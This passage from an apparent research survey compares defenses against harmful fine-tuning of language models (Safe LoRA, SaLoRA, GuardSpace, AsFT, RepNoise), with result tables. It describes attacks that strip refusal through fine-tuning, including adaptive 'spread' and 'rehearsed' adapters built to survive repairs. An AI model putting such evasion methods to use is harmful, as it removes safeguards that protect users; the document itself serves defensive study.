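A much simpler defense, adding ten safety examples to the mixed training data, did about as well as Safe LoRA on the Llama models. It gave harmfulness scores of 1.32 on Llama-2 and 1.24 on Llama-3, compared with 1.30 and 1.27 for Safe LoRA. Hsu and colleagues say that Safe LoRA's score on Llama-2 was at least 0.1 lower than its competitors', but it was only 0.02 lower than this one. Safety examples did little on Gemma, where the score was 3.39, or with the Alpaca dataset, where ten examples were a tiny fraction of the data.

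Safe LoRA also reduced harmfulness when harmful examples made up more of the summary data. At 30% harmful data, the harmfulness score on Llama-2 fell from 3.46 to 1.23, and at 50% it fell from 3.92 to 1.31. But Hsu and colleagues replaced 18 and 34 updates in these runs instead of 7. A provider would not know the share of harmful data, so it would need a threshold that results in the right number of replacements without that information.

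### Other models and ordinary tasks

In *SafeMERGE*, Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) reran Safe LoRA as a baseline on four models. They fine-tuned the models with LoRA on school mathematics and biomedical questions, with no harmful examples, and tried thresholds from 0.1 to 1.0. For harmful requests from the DirectHarm set, the table gives the share of answers that Llama Guard classified as unsafe.

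| Model and task | Before training | Ordinary LoRA | Safe LoRA | SafeMERGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, mathematics | 5.0% | 27.8% | 10.2% | 7.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, mathematics | 11.3% | 28.3% | 15.1% | 8.8% |
| Qwen-2-7B-Instruct, mathematics | 18.2% | 25.3% | 22.3% | 8.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, mathematics | 14.2% | 22.1% | 19.4% | 10.1% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, biomedicine | 5.0% | 12.5% | 10.7% | 8.1% |
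| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, biomedicine | 11.3% | 23.5% | 16.7% | 9.1% |
| Qwen-2-7B-Instruct, biomedicine | 18.2% | 26.0% | 19.5% | 8.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, biomedicine | 14.2% | 20.2% | 17.1% | 11.1% |

Safe LoRA always reduced the unsafe share, though never to its original level, and it lowered task accuracy by at most about 1.2 points. After mathematics training, it undid about three quarters of the damage on the Llama models and 34% to 42% on the Qwen models. After biomedical training, the figure ranged from 24% on Llama-2 to 83% on Qwen-2, so the benefit is hard to predict from the model alone.

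SafeMERGE keeps Safe LoRA's cosine test but changes what happens to an update that fails it. Djuhera and colleagues train a second adapter on safety examples and blend the two:

ΔW_merged = α ΔW_task + (1 − α) ΔW_safe

with α around 0.7 or 0.8. This made six of the eight models safer than they had been before fine-tuning. The safety adapter probably deserves much of the credit. With that adapter alone, Qwen-2's unsafe share fell from 18.2% to 6.8%, whereas Safe LoRA adds no new safety training and can at best undo the damage. The comparison therefore doesn't show that blending is a better correction than projecting.

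Djuhera and colleagues did find some support for choosing updates by direction. When they replaced the cosine test with the distance between the update and its projection, which also depends on the update's size, Llama-3.1's mathematics accuracy after merging fell from 78.5% to 42.1% and the unsafe share rose from 8.8% to 17.4%.

### Shrinking by degrees

*CSULoRA* (Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) replaces Safe LoRA's yes-or-no decision with graded shrinkage. It also starts from V, but uses only enough of V's leading directions to account for 95% of its squared size. This avoids the problem in the worked example, where V covered every direction and the exact projector had no effect.

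A weight matrix turns inputs into outputs, so they build one projector for the output side, P_L, and one for the input side, P_R. These split the update into four blocks:

- P_L ΔW P_R lies inside the alignment directions on both sides.
- P_L ΔW (I − P_R) lies inside them on the output side only.
- (I − P_L) ΔW P_R lies inside them on the input side only.
- (I − P_L) ΔW (I − P_R) lies outside them on both sides.

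CSULoRA leaves the block that is inside on both sides unchanged. It multiplies each other block b by

γ_b = 1 / (1 + λ_b), where λ_b = E_b / (E_in + 0.05 E_total)

E_b is the block's energy (the sum of its squared entries), E_in is the energy of the unchanged block, and E_total is that of the whole update. The factor γ_b comes from minimizing the distance to the original update plus a penalty on the block's energy, weighted by λ_b. CSULoRA then compresses the result back to the adapter's original rank.

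If 20% of an update's energy is inside on both sides and 50% is outside on both, then λ = 0.50 / (0.20 + 0.05) = 2, and the outside block keeps a third of its size. If the whole update were outside on both sides, λ would be 20 and less than 5% would remain, so the correction can nearly delete an update even though it is gradual.

Marchenko Breneur and colleagues trained two small models on 19,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 unsafe ones. The ordinary examples taught the models to follow detailed instructions about the form of an answer, and the task score measures how well the models followed them.

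| Method | Llama-3.2-3B, attack success | Llama-3.2-3B, task score | Gemma-3-4B, attack success | Gemma-3-4B, task score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2.7% | 73.6 | 2.5% | 76.5 |
| Ordinary LoRA | 60.6% | 83.0 | 48.9% | 84.4 |
| Safe LoRA | 62.1% | 80.9 | 4.0% | 85.1 |
| CSULoRA | 1.7% | 79.2 | 1.4% | 85.8 |

In a test by Marchenko Breneur and colleagues, Safe LoRA worked on Gemma but failed completely on Llama, where it lowered the task score without restoring refusal. They used τ = 0.5, the default in the published code. They also tried 0.35, the value from the original summary test, but it changed very few updates. Djuhera and colleagues found that thresholds of 0.65 to 0.75 worked best for SafeMERGE. Safe LoRA might have worked on Llama with a higher threshold, so the comparison is better evidence that τ is hard to set than of the best the method can do. The same test included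 *AlignGuard-LoRA*, which uses a Fisher-weighted penalty. With it, attack success was 71.5% on Llama and 49.2% on Gemma, no better than with ordinary LoRA.

CSULoRA restored refusal on both models without requiring a choice of threshold. It kept about 60% of the task-score gain from training on Llama and all of it on Gemma. These results come from one training run per model, and attack success was measured by searching for refusal phrases. The tests did not include uniform shrinkage as a control or an attacker who knew about the correction.

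### Removing the largest directions

The October 2026 study by Lee and colleagues that tested layer freezing also examined how well a defender can repair a model after the attack. The defender has the original and the attacked model but has not seen the training data. The researchers first tried adding the original refusal direction back into the attacked model's internal activity as it ran. On Llama-3.1-8B, this raised the refusal rate to 0.37 at best, compared with 0.92 before the attack. On Qwen2.5-14B, one setting raised it to 0.98, but the model also refused 66% of plainly harmless prompts.

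Editing the weight update worked better. One can write any update as a sum of simple terms,

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

where each term connects one input direction v to one output direction u, and the singular value σ gives its size. A rank-16 adapter has at most 16 terms. If a few large terms cause the loss of refusal, deleting them should bring refusal back.

Lee and colleagues took adapters trained on 5 to 100 harmful examples and deleted the two largest terms from every adapted matrix. Wherever the attack had succeeded, refusal returned to between 0.76 and 1.00 on Llama-3.1-8B and to 1.00 on Tulu-3-8B, OLMo-2-7B and Qwen2.5-14B. The repaired models hardly ever refused harmless prompts. Deleting two terms at random never raised refusal above 0.26, but this is a weak control because it left a much larger update behind. In Llama adapters trained on 100 harmful examples, the two largest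 terms held about 69% of the update's energy, whereas two random terms out of 16 would hold an eighth on average.

These adapters covered only the attention matrices, and training stopped after three passes. Lee and colleagues varied both settings on Llama-3.1-8B. Extending the adapter to all seven matrices in each layer reduced refusal after the repair from 99% of its original level to 74%. Longer training weakened the repair further. The table shows averages for the wider adapter. Its third row is a rough estimate from the two rows above it.

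| Passes over the data | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the update | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| Energy in the two largest terms | 50% | 55% | 59% | 60% | 61% |
| Size left after removing them | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.44 |
| Refusal after removing them | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.41 | 0.34 |

The deletion left about three times as much behind after eight training passes as after one, even though the two largest terms held a growing share of the update's energy, because the whole update grew faster than that share. A customer who can choose the number of passes, as with GPT-3.5 Turbo's fine-tuning service, might therefore weaken this repair without knowing that it exists.

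Lee and colleagues then tested an attacker who knows about the repair and trains the adapter to spread its energy evenly over all 16 terms. The two largest terms held only 15% of the energy. After the repair, refusal was 0.00 and Llama Guard still rated 94% to 98% of answers unsafe. By the same rough estimate, the deletion left an update of 0.21, about the same as after two passes of ordinary training, where refusal recovered to 0.79, so the size of the remaining update does not explain the failure. The remaining terms were apparently enough to produce compliance by themselves.

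This attacker has to control the training objective, which a customer who only uploads data cannot do. The attack is a more realistic threat to a company that hosts adapters its customers trained themselves. That company could at least detect the attack, because an evenly spread update looks unusual. On a scale where 1 means perfectly even, the spread adapters scored 0.97, and none of 75 adapters trained on ordinary data scored above 0.55. Weakening the spread lowered the score, but never below 0.80.

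The same measure was poor at predicting ordinary failures. Lee and colleagues set the threshold to allow false positives on 5% of ordinary adapters. The repair had failed in 14 cases. The measure flagged the three spread adapters but missed the other 11, ten of which were plain harmful fine-tuning with longer training or more matrices.

Deleting terms also removes some of what the model learned from a customer's data. Lee and colleagues took nine adapters trained on a mixture of ordinary and harmful data and deleted the fewest terms that restored refusal, between one and four. The models kept 98% of their improvement in the probability they gave to reference answers, but only 28% of their improvement in word overlap between their own answers and those references. Judged by the probabilities alone, the repair would seem to remove almost none of what the models had learned.

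### Projection against plain shrinkage

Lee and colleagues also ran the control that the original Safe LoRA tests lacked. On Llama-3.1-8B, they compared a Safe LoRA-style projection with scaling each update down to the size it would have after projection. Their projection divides VVᵀ by the square of V's largest singular value, as in the last row of the worked example's table. The cosines are the same as in Safe LoRA, so a given threshold selects the same updates, but the projection shrinks them by a different amount.

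The table gives refusal after each repair, for models trained on 100 harmful examples. Before repair, refusal was at most 0.06. The "spread" attack is the one just described. In the "rehearsed" attack, the attacker repeatedly deletes the two largest terms during training so that the adapter learns to work without them.

| Attack | Projection, τ = 0.5 | Projection, τ = 0.7 | Projection, τ = 1 | Shrinkage to the same size as τ = 1 |
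|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, seven matrices, five passes | 0.00–0.04 | 0.52–0.80 | 0.88–0.96 | 0.48–0.78 |
| Ordinary, attention only, three passes | 0.00 | 0.06–0.12 | 0.80–0.94 | 0.28–0.70 |
| Spread | 0.02–0.06 | 0.94–0.98 | 0.94–0.98 | 0.94–0.98 |
| Rehearsed | 0.82–0.92 | 0.94–0.96 | 0.92–0.94 | 0.92–0.94 |

On ordinary attacks, the projection restored clearly more refusal than shrinkage did, so the direction of the update matters. But shrinkage alone also restored a good deal of refusal, so Safe LoRA's success in a test without this control is not enough to show that it found a safety subspace. On the spread and rehearsed attacks, the projection had no advantage over shrinkage. Both attacks produce small updates, less than half the size of those from five passes of ordinary training. At τ = 1 the projection left only about 8% of the spread update, which may be too small to do much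 whatever its direction.

At τ = 0.5 the projection did almost nothing against three of the four attacks, consistent with Safe LoRA's failure on Llama-3.2-3B at the same threshold. It worked reliably only at τ = 1, where it changes essentially every update and shrinks it to 8% to 17% of its original size. Hsu and colleagues had needed to change only 11% of the updates on Llama-2. Shrinking every update this much could erase much of what the model learned from a customer's data. Lee and colleagues could not measure that loss because these adapters were trained only on harmful examples.

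The spread and rehearsed attackers had prepared for the deletion of the two largest terms, and the projection restored refusal against both. An attacker who expected the projection would instead look for an update that still removes refusal after being projected. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that publishing the method may make such attacks possible, but neither they nor Lee and colleagues tested one.

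## Keeping training out of a safety subspace: SaLoRA and GuardSpace

Safe LoRA moves a finished update onto directions that alignment training used. Two other methods keep the update away from directions that safety depends on while the model trains. *SaLoRA* (Li, Si and colleagues, 2025) protects part of each layer's output. *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes GuardSpace, which constrains the adapter so that it doesn't change how the model responds to harmful prompts. Both groups reported that models mostly kept their original safety and still learned their tasks. But when another group included 5% harmful data in the fine-tuning set, SaLoRA prevented little of the damage. A study of five models also found no subspace that serves safety alone.

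### Onto one direction or away from another

Both approaches use terms such as "safety subspace" and "projection", but they can give opposite results. Suppose an update changes a layer's two outputs by (3, 4). If alignment training moved the model along (1, 0), projecting the update onto that direction keeps only the first number and gives (3, 0). The other approach avoids a safety direction by subtracting the part of the update that lies along it, so the result depends on that direction.

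| Safety direction | Angle to the alignment direction | Update after avoiding it |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0° | (0, 4) |
| (0.71, 0.71) | 45° | (−0.5, 0.5) |
| (0, 1) | 90° | (3, 0) |

If the safety and alignment directions are the same, each approach keeps exactly what the other discards. They agree here only if the two directions are at right angles.

Projecting an update onto the alignment directions can preserve changes that undo alignment, because the projection keeps movement both along a direction and against it. Subtracting Safe LoRA's alignment matrix V would turn the aligned model back into the base model, and the exact projector onto V leaves this update unchanged. The graded method of Marchenko Breneur and colleagues would also keep nearly all of it, since it preserves whatever lies within the leading alignment directions. Keeping updates out of the safety directions would block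 at least part of this reversal, but training could still move in every other direction, and some of those may also affect refusal.

### SaLoRA: protecting part of the output

SaLoRA's developers trained simple classifiers on the activations of Llama-2-7B-Chat to distinguish harmful prompts with safe answers from ordinary ones. After LoRA fine-tuning, the same classifiers' accuracy fell by more than 10% at each layer. The developers concluded that fine-tuning changes the representations that trigger refusal, and designed SaLoRA to preserve them.

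The method needs a few hundred harmful prompts with safe responses. For each adapted weight matrix W, let the columns of X be the inputs that the matrix receives on these examples. A singular value decomposition of the outputs WX finds the directions in which they are largest, and the top 32 become the columns of U. The fixed matrix

C = I − UUᵀ

removes those 32 directions from any vector. If G is the product of the adapter's two trained matrices and G₀ is its starting value, the weight update is

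ΔW = C(G − G₀), so UᵀΔW = 0

Whatever the adapter learns, it cannot change this matrix's output for a given input along the protected directions. If the matrix has 4,096 outputs, the adapter can still change its output along the other 4,064 directions.

An ordinary LoRA adapter starts at zero, but SaLoRA's starts from large components of W that are relevant to the customer's examples. SaLoRA subtracts this starting value so that the model is initially unchanged. Without this starting point, SaLoRA learned to answer commonsense questions less well than ordinary LoRA did. The projection therefore seems to hinder learning more than one would expect from losing 32 directions, perhaps because ordinary tasks use those directions too.

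In the main safety test, four models were each trained for one epoch on Alpaca. Llama Guard then judged their answers to AdvBench prompts not used to build C. The table gives the share of answers judged unsafe when the adapters had rank 16. PiSSA is a LoRA variant that also initializes its adapter from large components of W but has no protective projection.

| Model | Before training | LoRA | PiSSA | Safe LoRA | SaLoRA |
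|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0.0% | 23.7% | 31.7% | 15.7% | 3.5% |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 0.0% | 15.7% | 17.4% | 10.1% | 2.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.4% | 11.7% | 13.8% | 8.5% | 2.9% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 47.8% | 82.5% | 83.3% | 63.0% | 31.7% |

PiSSA did slightly worse than LoRA on all four models, so SaLoRA's starting point probably does not explain its safety. A projection that removes 32 random directions would be a better control. SaLoRA also made Mistral safer than it was before training, which preserving the model's representations would not do by itself. Li and colleagues suggest that training made the safety features relatively stronger by weakening other features.

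SaLoRA did not reduce task performance. After training on commonsense questions, Llama-2-7B-Chat averaged 62.9% accuracy on eight tests with SaLoRA and 59.2% with LoRA. Its share of unsafe answers was 0.0% with SaLoRA and 7.8% with LoRA. But these experiments used only ordinary training data, and the safety test prompts came from the same collection as the prompts that defined the protected directions.

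### SaLoRA with harmful data

In a May 2026 survey, a different group, Li and colleagues, included SaLoRA in tests of fine-tuning on Alpaca, with and without 250 harmful examples (5%). The table compares refusal rates on 100 harmful requests.

| Model and training data | Before training | LoRA | SaLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, ordinary | 82% | 95% | 99% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, ordinary | 100% | 99% | 99% |
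| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, 5% harmful | 82% | 4% | 16% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, 5% harmful | 100% | 6% | 12% |

The 99% with ordinary data is weak evidence for SaLoRA, because ordinary LoRA had done almost no damage for it to prevent. With 5% harmful data, SaLoRA lowered attack success only from 96% to 84% on Llama and from 94% to 88% on Qwen. The difference on Qwen is six answers out of 100, which could be chance. The survey recommends SaLoRA for preventing accidental damage, but not as a sufficient defense against explicitly harmful examples.

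### GuardSpace: ignoring harmful inputs

SaLoRA restricts how an update can change a layer's output, while GuardSpace restricts which inputs the update acts on. Suppose a layer has two inputs and two outputs. Harmful prompts activate only the first input, ordinary prompts activate only the second, and refusal depends on the first output. The update is a matrix [[a, b], [c, d]], where each inner bracket is a row.

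| Method | Update that remains | Change on a harmful prompt | Change on an ordinary prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | [[a, b], [c, d]] | (a, c) | (b, d) |
| SaLoRA | [[0, 0], [c, d]] | (0, c) | (0, d) |
| GuardSpace | [[0, b], [0, d]] | (0, 0) | (b, d) |

SaLoRA lets c change how the layer responds to harmful prompts. The next layer receives this change in its input, and its original weights can convert it into a change along its own protected directions. Safety can therefore weaken across the network even though every layer satisfies its constraint exactly. This may be why harmful training data defeated SaLoRA so easily, though no one has traced the effect in those models.

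To build GuardSpace's projector, Zhang and colleagues run harmful prompts through the model and collect the inputs to each matrix as the columns of X. They compute H = XXᵀ, whose eigenvectors are directions in the input space and whose eigenvalues measure how strongly the prompts activate them. If the columns of Q are the eigenvectors with eigenvalue zero, which none of the prompts activate, then

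P = QQᵀ and ΔW = (G − G₀)P, so ΔWX = 0

The layer's output on the sampled prompts therefore stays the same. The next layer receives the same input, so its output is also unchanged, and so on through the prediction of the answer's first token. This guarantee does not cover later tokens of the answer or harmful prompts that activate other directions.

The guarantee may also be only approximate in practice. With ten tokens each, 520 prompts would give 5,200 input vectors, more than the 4,096 dimensions of a typical matrix input in Llama-2-7B. H might then have no eigenvalue of exactly zero, and a practical projector would have to treat some directions that harmful prompts activate weakly as if they were not activated at all.

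GuardSpace also chooses the adapter's starting weights. It decomposes WH = UΣVᵀ, which gives W = UΣVᵀH⁻¹. The components of W with the smallest singular values contribute least to the layer's output on harmful prompts, so GuardSpace uses the smallest 128 as the starting adapter and freezes the rest of W. H can be inverted only if its eigenvalues are nonzero, so Zhang and colleagues add a small amount to its diagonal where necessary.

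They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on school mathematics with up to 20% harmful examples. A moderation classifier judged the model's answers to new harmful prompts, and the table gives the share it flagged as unsafe. Before this training, the classifier flagged 2.4% of answers, and the model's mathematics accuracy was 13.8%.

| Harmful data | Unsafe, LoRA | Unsafe, Safe LoRA | Unsafe, GuardSpace | Accuracy, LoRA | Accuracy, GuardSpace |
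|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.8% | 8.8% | 2.8% | 24.6% | 26.0% |
| 5% | 40.8% | 22.8% | 1.2% | 27.2% | 28.6% |
| 10% | 56.0% | 36.0% | 3.6% | 23.8% | 28.0% |
| 15% | 34.0% | 33.2% | 2.8% | 22.4% | 22.4% |
| 20% | 60.0% | 40.8% | 2.4% | 24.6% | 24.4% |

The LoRA results are noisy, as the drop at 15% shows, but GuardSpace kept the model near its original level of safety throughout. It also kept other models safer than LoRA did when they were trained on mathematics. The unsafe share was 3.2% for Qwen-2-7B-Instruct, compared with 30.0% with LoRA, and 2.8% for Gemma-2-9B-IT, compared with 50.0%. The Gemma results give little evidence of how much GuardSpace hinders learning, however, because both methods left the model worse at mathematics than before.

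The projector provides nearly all of the protection. At 10% harmful data, the unsafe share was 5.2% with the projector and an ordinary starting adapter. It was 52.0% with the special starting adapter and no projector, barely better than LoRA's 56.0%. Starting the adapter from components that matter little for safety does not stop training from moving into those that matter more.

Protection also depended on how many harmful prompts Zhang and colleagues used to build the projector. With 120 prompts, 24.8% of answers were unsafe, compared with about 4% to 6% with more than 220. The source of the prompts made less difference. Zhang and colleagues did not compare the projector with a random one of the same rank in their main tests, but it seems unlikely that the projector reduced unsafe answers by weakening learning in general, since mathematics accuracy matched or exceeded LoRA's in almost every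 run.

These are the developers' own results, and the main experiments don't compare GuardSpace with SaLoRA or test a customer who designs data to get around the projector. Harmful requests that differ greatly from the sampled prompts would be a harder test. Both methods also work only if a provider or cooperative user applies them.

### AsFT: a penalty for leaving the alignment directions

AsFT, by Yang and colleagues, is closer to Safe LoRA than to SaLoRA. It takes the alignment directions as its guide and penalizes movement away from them during training. In simplified form, the loss is

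L_task + λ ‖(I − P_V)ΔW‖²

where P_V projects onto the alignment directions and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In GuardSpace's mathematics tests, AsFT's unsafe share rose from 2.4% with no harmful data to 20.8% at 20%. As with the Fisher-based penalty, a strong enough training signal can outweigh a fixed λ.

In October 2026, Kim and colleagues tested AsFT on six models with ordinary mathematics data. They averaged attack success rates over plain harmful requests and three kinds of adversarial prompts, and identified refusals by their opening phrases.

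| Model | Attack success, ordinary → AsFT | Task accuracy, ordinary → AsFT |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 20.8% → 5.3% | 41.2% → 19.7% |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 10.0% → 0.9% | 45.9% → 28.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 8.7% → 7.1% | 21.5% → 7.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 9.3% → 3.4% | 12.1% → 5.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 3.6% → 3.7% | 67.3% → 71.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B-IT | 5.4% → 4.8% | 69.8% → 36.6% |

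AsFT made five of the models safer, but their accuracy was 38% to 64% lower than after ordinary training. In GuardSpace's tests, AsFT scored about as well as LoRA on mathematics. The difference may come from the choice of λ or from Kim and colleagues' use of full fine-tuning. A weaker penalty might have preserved more accuracy but left the models somewhat less safe.

### Looking for a subspace that serves only safety

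In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption behind many of these defenses on the base and aligned versions of Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-2-7B and three sizes of Qwen-2.5. Since alignment also teaches models to follow instructions, they made a third version of each model by training the base version only on safe answers.

For each matrix, they took the k leading directions of the difference between the base model and the aligned or safety-trained model. As controls, they used k randomly chosen directions of the same difference and k directions from a random matrix.

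They first trained models separately on 20,000 mathematics problems and 4,000 harmful examples, then projected each update onto the chosen directions. The fraction of the update's energy that remained was

‖P_kΔW‖² / ‖ΔW‖²

The energy of an update rose in proportion to k and was about the same for mathematics and harmful updates, whichever set of directions was used. It therefore did not distinguish harmful updates from mathematics ones.

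Ponkshe and colleagues report that, among directions with equal energy, the leading alignment directions preserved more of the gain in mathematics than random ones did, but also more of the increase in harmfulness. They conclude that any change to the weights in these leading directions has a large effect, useful or harmful.

The difference between the leading directions and the controls was sometimes small. On Llama-3.2-1B, harmful training raised the harmfulness score from 2.80 to 4.07 on a scale from 1 to 5. With 75% of the directions kept, the score was 3.66 for the leading directions and about 3.55 for both controls. On Qwen-2.5-1.5B, the score was 1.90 for the leading directions and 1.92 and 1.83 for the controls.

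In their next experiment, which was closer to what a provider would face, they trained on a mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful data, then removed the leading alignment directions from the update. Harmfulness and mathematics accuracy fell together. The trade-off was worse than when they removed random directions, which reduced harmfulness by about the same amount but lowered accuracy less.

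They also measured how much the main directions of different updates overlap. If the columns of Q₁ and Q₂ are perpendicular unit vectors that span two subspaces with k₁ and k₂ dimensions, the overlap is

‖Q₁ᵀQ₂‖² / min(k₁, k₂)

The overlap between two subspaces is 0 if they are perpendicular and 1 if they are identical. If training on harmful data mainly reversed safety training, the harmful and safety updates should overlap more than the other pairs. But of the three pairs among the useful, harmful and safety updates, the harmful and safety pair never had the highest overlap and sometimes had the lowest. In another experiment, harmful and helpful prompts also activated overlapping subspaces.

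Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that safety is entangled with general learning, so projection is unlikely to reduce harmfulness without a similar loss of usefulness. Their experiments challenge methods that derive a safety subspace from weight differences, such as Safe LoRA and AsFT, more directly than SaLoRA and GuardSpace. In the mixed-data test, they also removed directions only after training. A model trained under a constraint may learn its task in another way, but it may also still learn to comply with harmful requests.

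### A constraint without a pure safety subspace

A defender could accept these findings and still argue that a constraint can be useful without a subspace reserved for safety. GuardSpace, for example, only needs the inputs from harmful and ordinary prompts to differ enough for the adapter to ignore the harmful ones and learn from the ordinary ones. The two kinds of prompt can activate mostly the same directions and still differ in a few. In their study of layer freezing, Lee and colleagues trained classifiers that could usually tell them apart.

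Overlap between the activations of harmful and ordinary prompts does not rule out a constraint, but it makes larger updates necessary and protection less reliable on prompts outside the sample. Suppose the sampled harmful prompts activate (1, 0) and ordinary prompts activate (0.8, 0.6). An update that leaves the outputs for the sampled harmful prompts unchanged can use only the second coordinate, so it needs a weight of 1/0.6 ≈ 1.67 to change the ordinary output by 1. If a new harmful prompt activates (0.98, 0.2), the update changes its output by 0.33. If ordinary prompts instead activate (0.99, 0.14), the weight must be about 7.1, and the output for the new harmful prompt changes by 1.4, more than for the ordinary ones.

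GuardSpace's results support the defender's reply, since the model learned mathematics and stayed safe even when 20% of the data was harmful. Results from Kim and colleagues' own method also support it for ordinary data. The method rewrites the weights in terms of activity on safety examples, then freezes 10% of the coefficients. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, it reduced attack success from 20.8% to 6.9% and task accuracy from 41.2% to 39.0%. Freezing important weights without the change of coordinates gave 9.2% attack success and 40.4% accuracy, so the change made the model somewhat safer but slightly less accurate.

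SaLoRA also does not need a pure safety subspace. It worked in its developers' tests on ordinary data, but in an outside test its constraint was loose enough that fine-tuning on 250 harmful examples removed most refusals. It is still unknown whether GuardSpace's stricter constraint would hold up in a similar test.

### Comparing safety at a given level of capability

A defense can look safe because the model has learned less, and measured safety can also depend on when training stops. Vishnubhotla and colleagues therefore argue that researchers should choose the training settings that give the best task performance and compare safety at those settings. In June 2026, they did this for Safe LoRA but not for SaLoRA or AsFT. They varied the adapter's rank, the layers it covered and the number of training passes, then selected the most accurate version of each model. The table gives task accuracy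 and the share of answers that Llama Guard judged harmful.

| Model and task | Accuracy, LoRA → Safe LoRA | Harmful, LoRA → Safe LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, mathematics | 35.8% → 32.7% | 11.2% → 7.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 68.5% → 67.8% | 6.9% → 3.2% |
| Qwen3-4B, mathematics | 72.8% → 79.1% | 8.5% → 6.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 76.8% → 81.6% | 7.0% → 5.9% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, science | 55.4% → 47.4% | 10.8% → 8.3% |
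| Llama-3.1-8B, science | 74.1% → 69.9% | 3.6% → 6.7% |
| Qwen3-4B, science | 75.3% → 76.8% | 14.2% → 8.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, science | 77.7% → 75.9% | 5.7% → 9.7% |

Safe LoRA improved safety on mathematics for all four models and raised accuracy on the Qwen models. On science, it made both 8B models less accurate and more harmful. Choosing the safest version instead of the most accurate one could greatly reduce accuracy. On Llama-3.1-8B, that choice reduced harmful answers in the mathematics test to 2.5% but lowered accuracy to 49.7%.

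Vishnubhotla and colleagues also point out that the original SaLoRA and Safe LoRA papers used different layers, training settings, harmful questions and judges, so their published scores can't be used to rank the methods. SaLoRA's main safety test stopped after one pass over Alpaca, when harmfulness in the Vishnubhotla team's experiments was often near its peak. A longer test might have shown less damage from ordinary LoRA and a smaller benefit from SaLoRA.

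A defense can also score as safer because it keeps a model's answers coherent. After Qwen3-4B was trained on multiple-choice science questions, Llama Guard classified 48.7% of its answers to safety questions as harmful with LoRA and 5.8% with Safe LoRA. Many of the LoRA answers were single letters, which Llama Guard misclassifies as harmful. Zhang and colleagues tested GuardSpace partly on sentiment and news classification, where the expected answers are also short labels. GuardSpace's scores on those tasks would be easier to interpret if the paper also reported how many answers to harmful prompts were coherent.

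## Representation noising

Most of the defenses described so far work only if the person who trains the model applies them. *Representation Noising* (Rosati, Wehner and colleagues, 2024) proposed RepNoise, which changes the weights before release and doesn't restrict how an attacker trains the model afterward. In the main tests, a defended Llama-2-7B-Chat remained nearly harmless after training on 10,000 harmful examples. Later that year, another team broke the defense by shuffling the training data and repeating the attack, and found that 100 harmless examples could undo most of it. Members of the original team have since tried a different approach and proved that an attacker can undo that approach too.

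### Four conditions for immunity

RepNoise is based on the idea that refusal training leaves harmful representations in place, so a short training run can reuse them. Rosati and colleagues wanted to damage these representations so that an attacker would have to rebuild them.

They judged the result by four conditions from *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks*, an earlier paper from the same group:

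- *Resistance*: harmful training does not push the model's harmfulness above a threshold φ that the defender chooses. Resistance is strong if this holds for any number of training steps. It is weak if it holds only for as many steps as the attacker can afford.
- *Stability*: the defended model does about as well as the original on harmless tasks.
- *Generalization*: the defense works against harmful examples that the defender did not have. These may come from the same domain as the defender's examples or, in the harder case, from a different one.
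- *Trainability*: users can still train the model on harmless data in about the same number of steps.

A defense does not have to keep the model trainable, since a model that cannot learn anything is also safe from attack. But honest users would then have a reason to break the defense, and might share their method. The paper recommends setting the threshold φ at the model's harmfulness before the attack, so a model would not count as defended just because it ends up less harmful than an attacked model with no defense.

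### The three terms of the loss

RepNoise trains the model before release to minimize

L = ℓ_stability + α ℓ_noise − β ℓ_ascent

The first term, ℓ_stability, is the ordinary loss on safe answers, and it preserves normal behavior. The third, ℓ_ascent, is the loss on harmful answers. It has a minus sign, so training raises it and makes harmful answers less probable. Rosati and colleagues compute it at every layer by applying the model's output layer to that layer's activations. In practice they use its logarithm, because the loss can grow without limit and would otherwise dominate the other terms.

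The second term, ℓ_noise, pushes the activations for harmful answers toward Gaussian noise (random numbers from a bell curve) at every layer. To measure how far apart the activations and the noise are, Rosati and colleagues use maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares two collections of points. In its simplest form,

MMD² = average k(a, a′) + average k(n, n′) − 2 × average k(a, n)

where a and a′ are activations, n and n′ are noise samples, and k is a similarity score that is 1 for identical points and falls toward 0 as they move apart. The distance is zero if activations resemble noise samples as much as they resemble each other.

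For example, suppose each activation is a single number, the noise samples are −1 and 1, and k(x, y) = exp(−(x − y)²/2).

| Harmful activations | MMD² |
|---|---|
| 4 and 5 | 1.37 |
| 0 and 0 | 0.35 |
| −1 and 1 | 0.00 |

The second pair has the same average as the noise but not the same spread, so MMD still detects a difference.

The third pair shows a gap between the theory and the method. Rosati and colleagues argue that if the activations for each input followed the noise distribution, they would contain no information about that input. But MMD compares the whole batch with noise. If one harmful answer always produces −1 and another always produces 1, the distance is zero even though the activation still identifies the answer.

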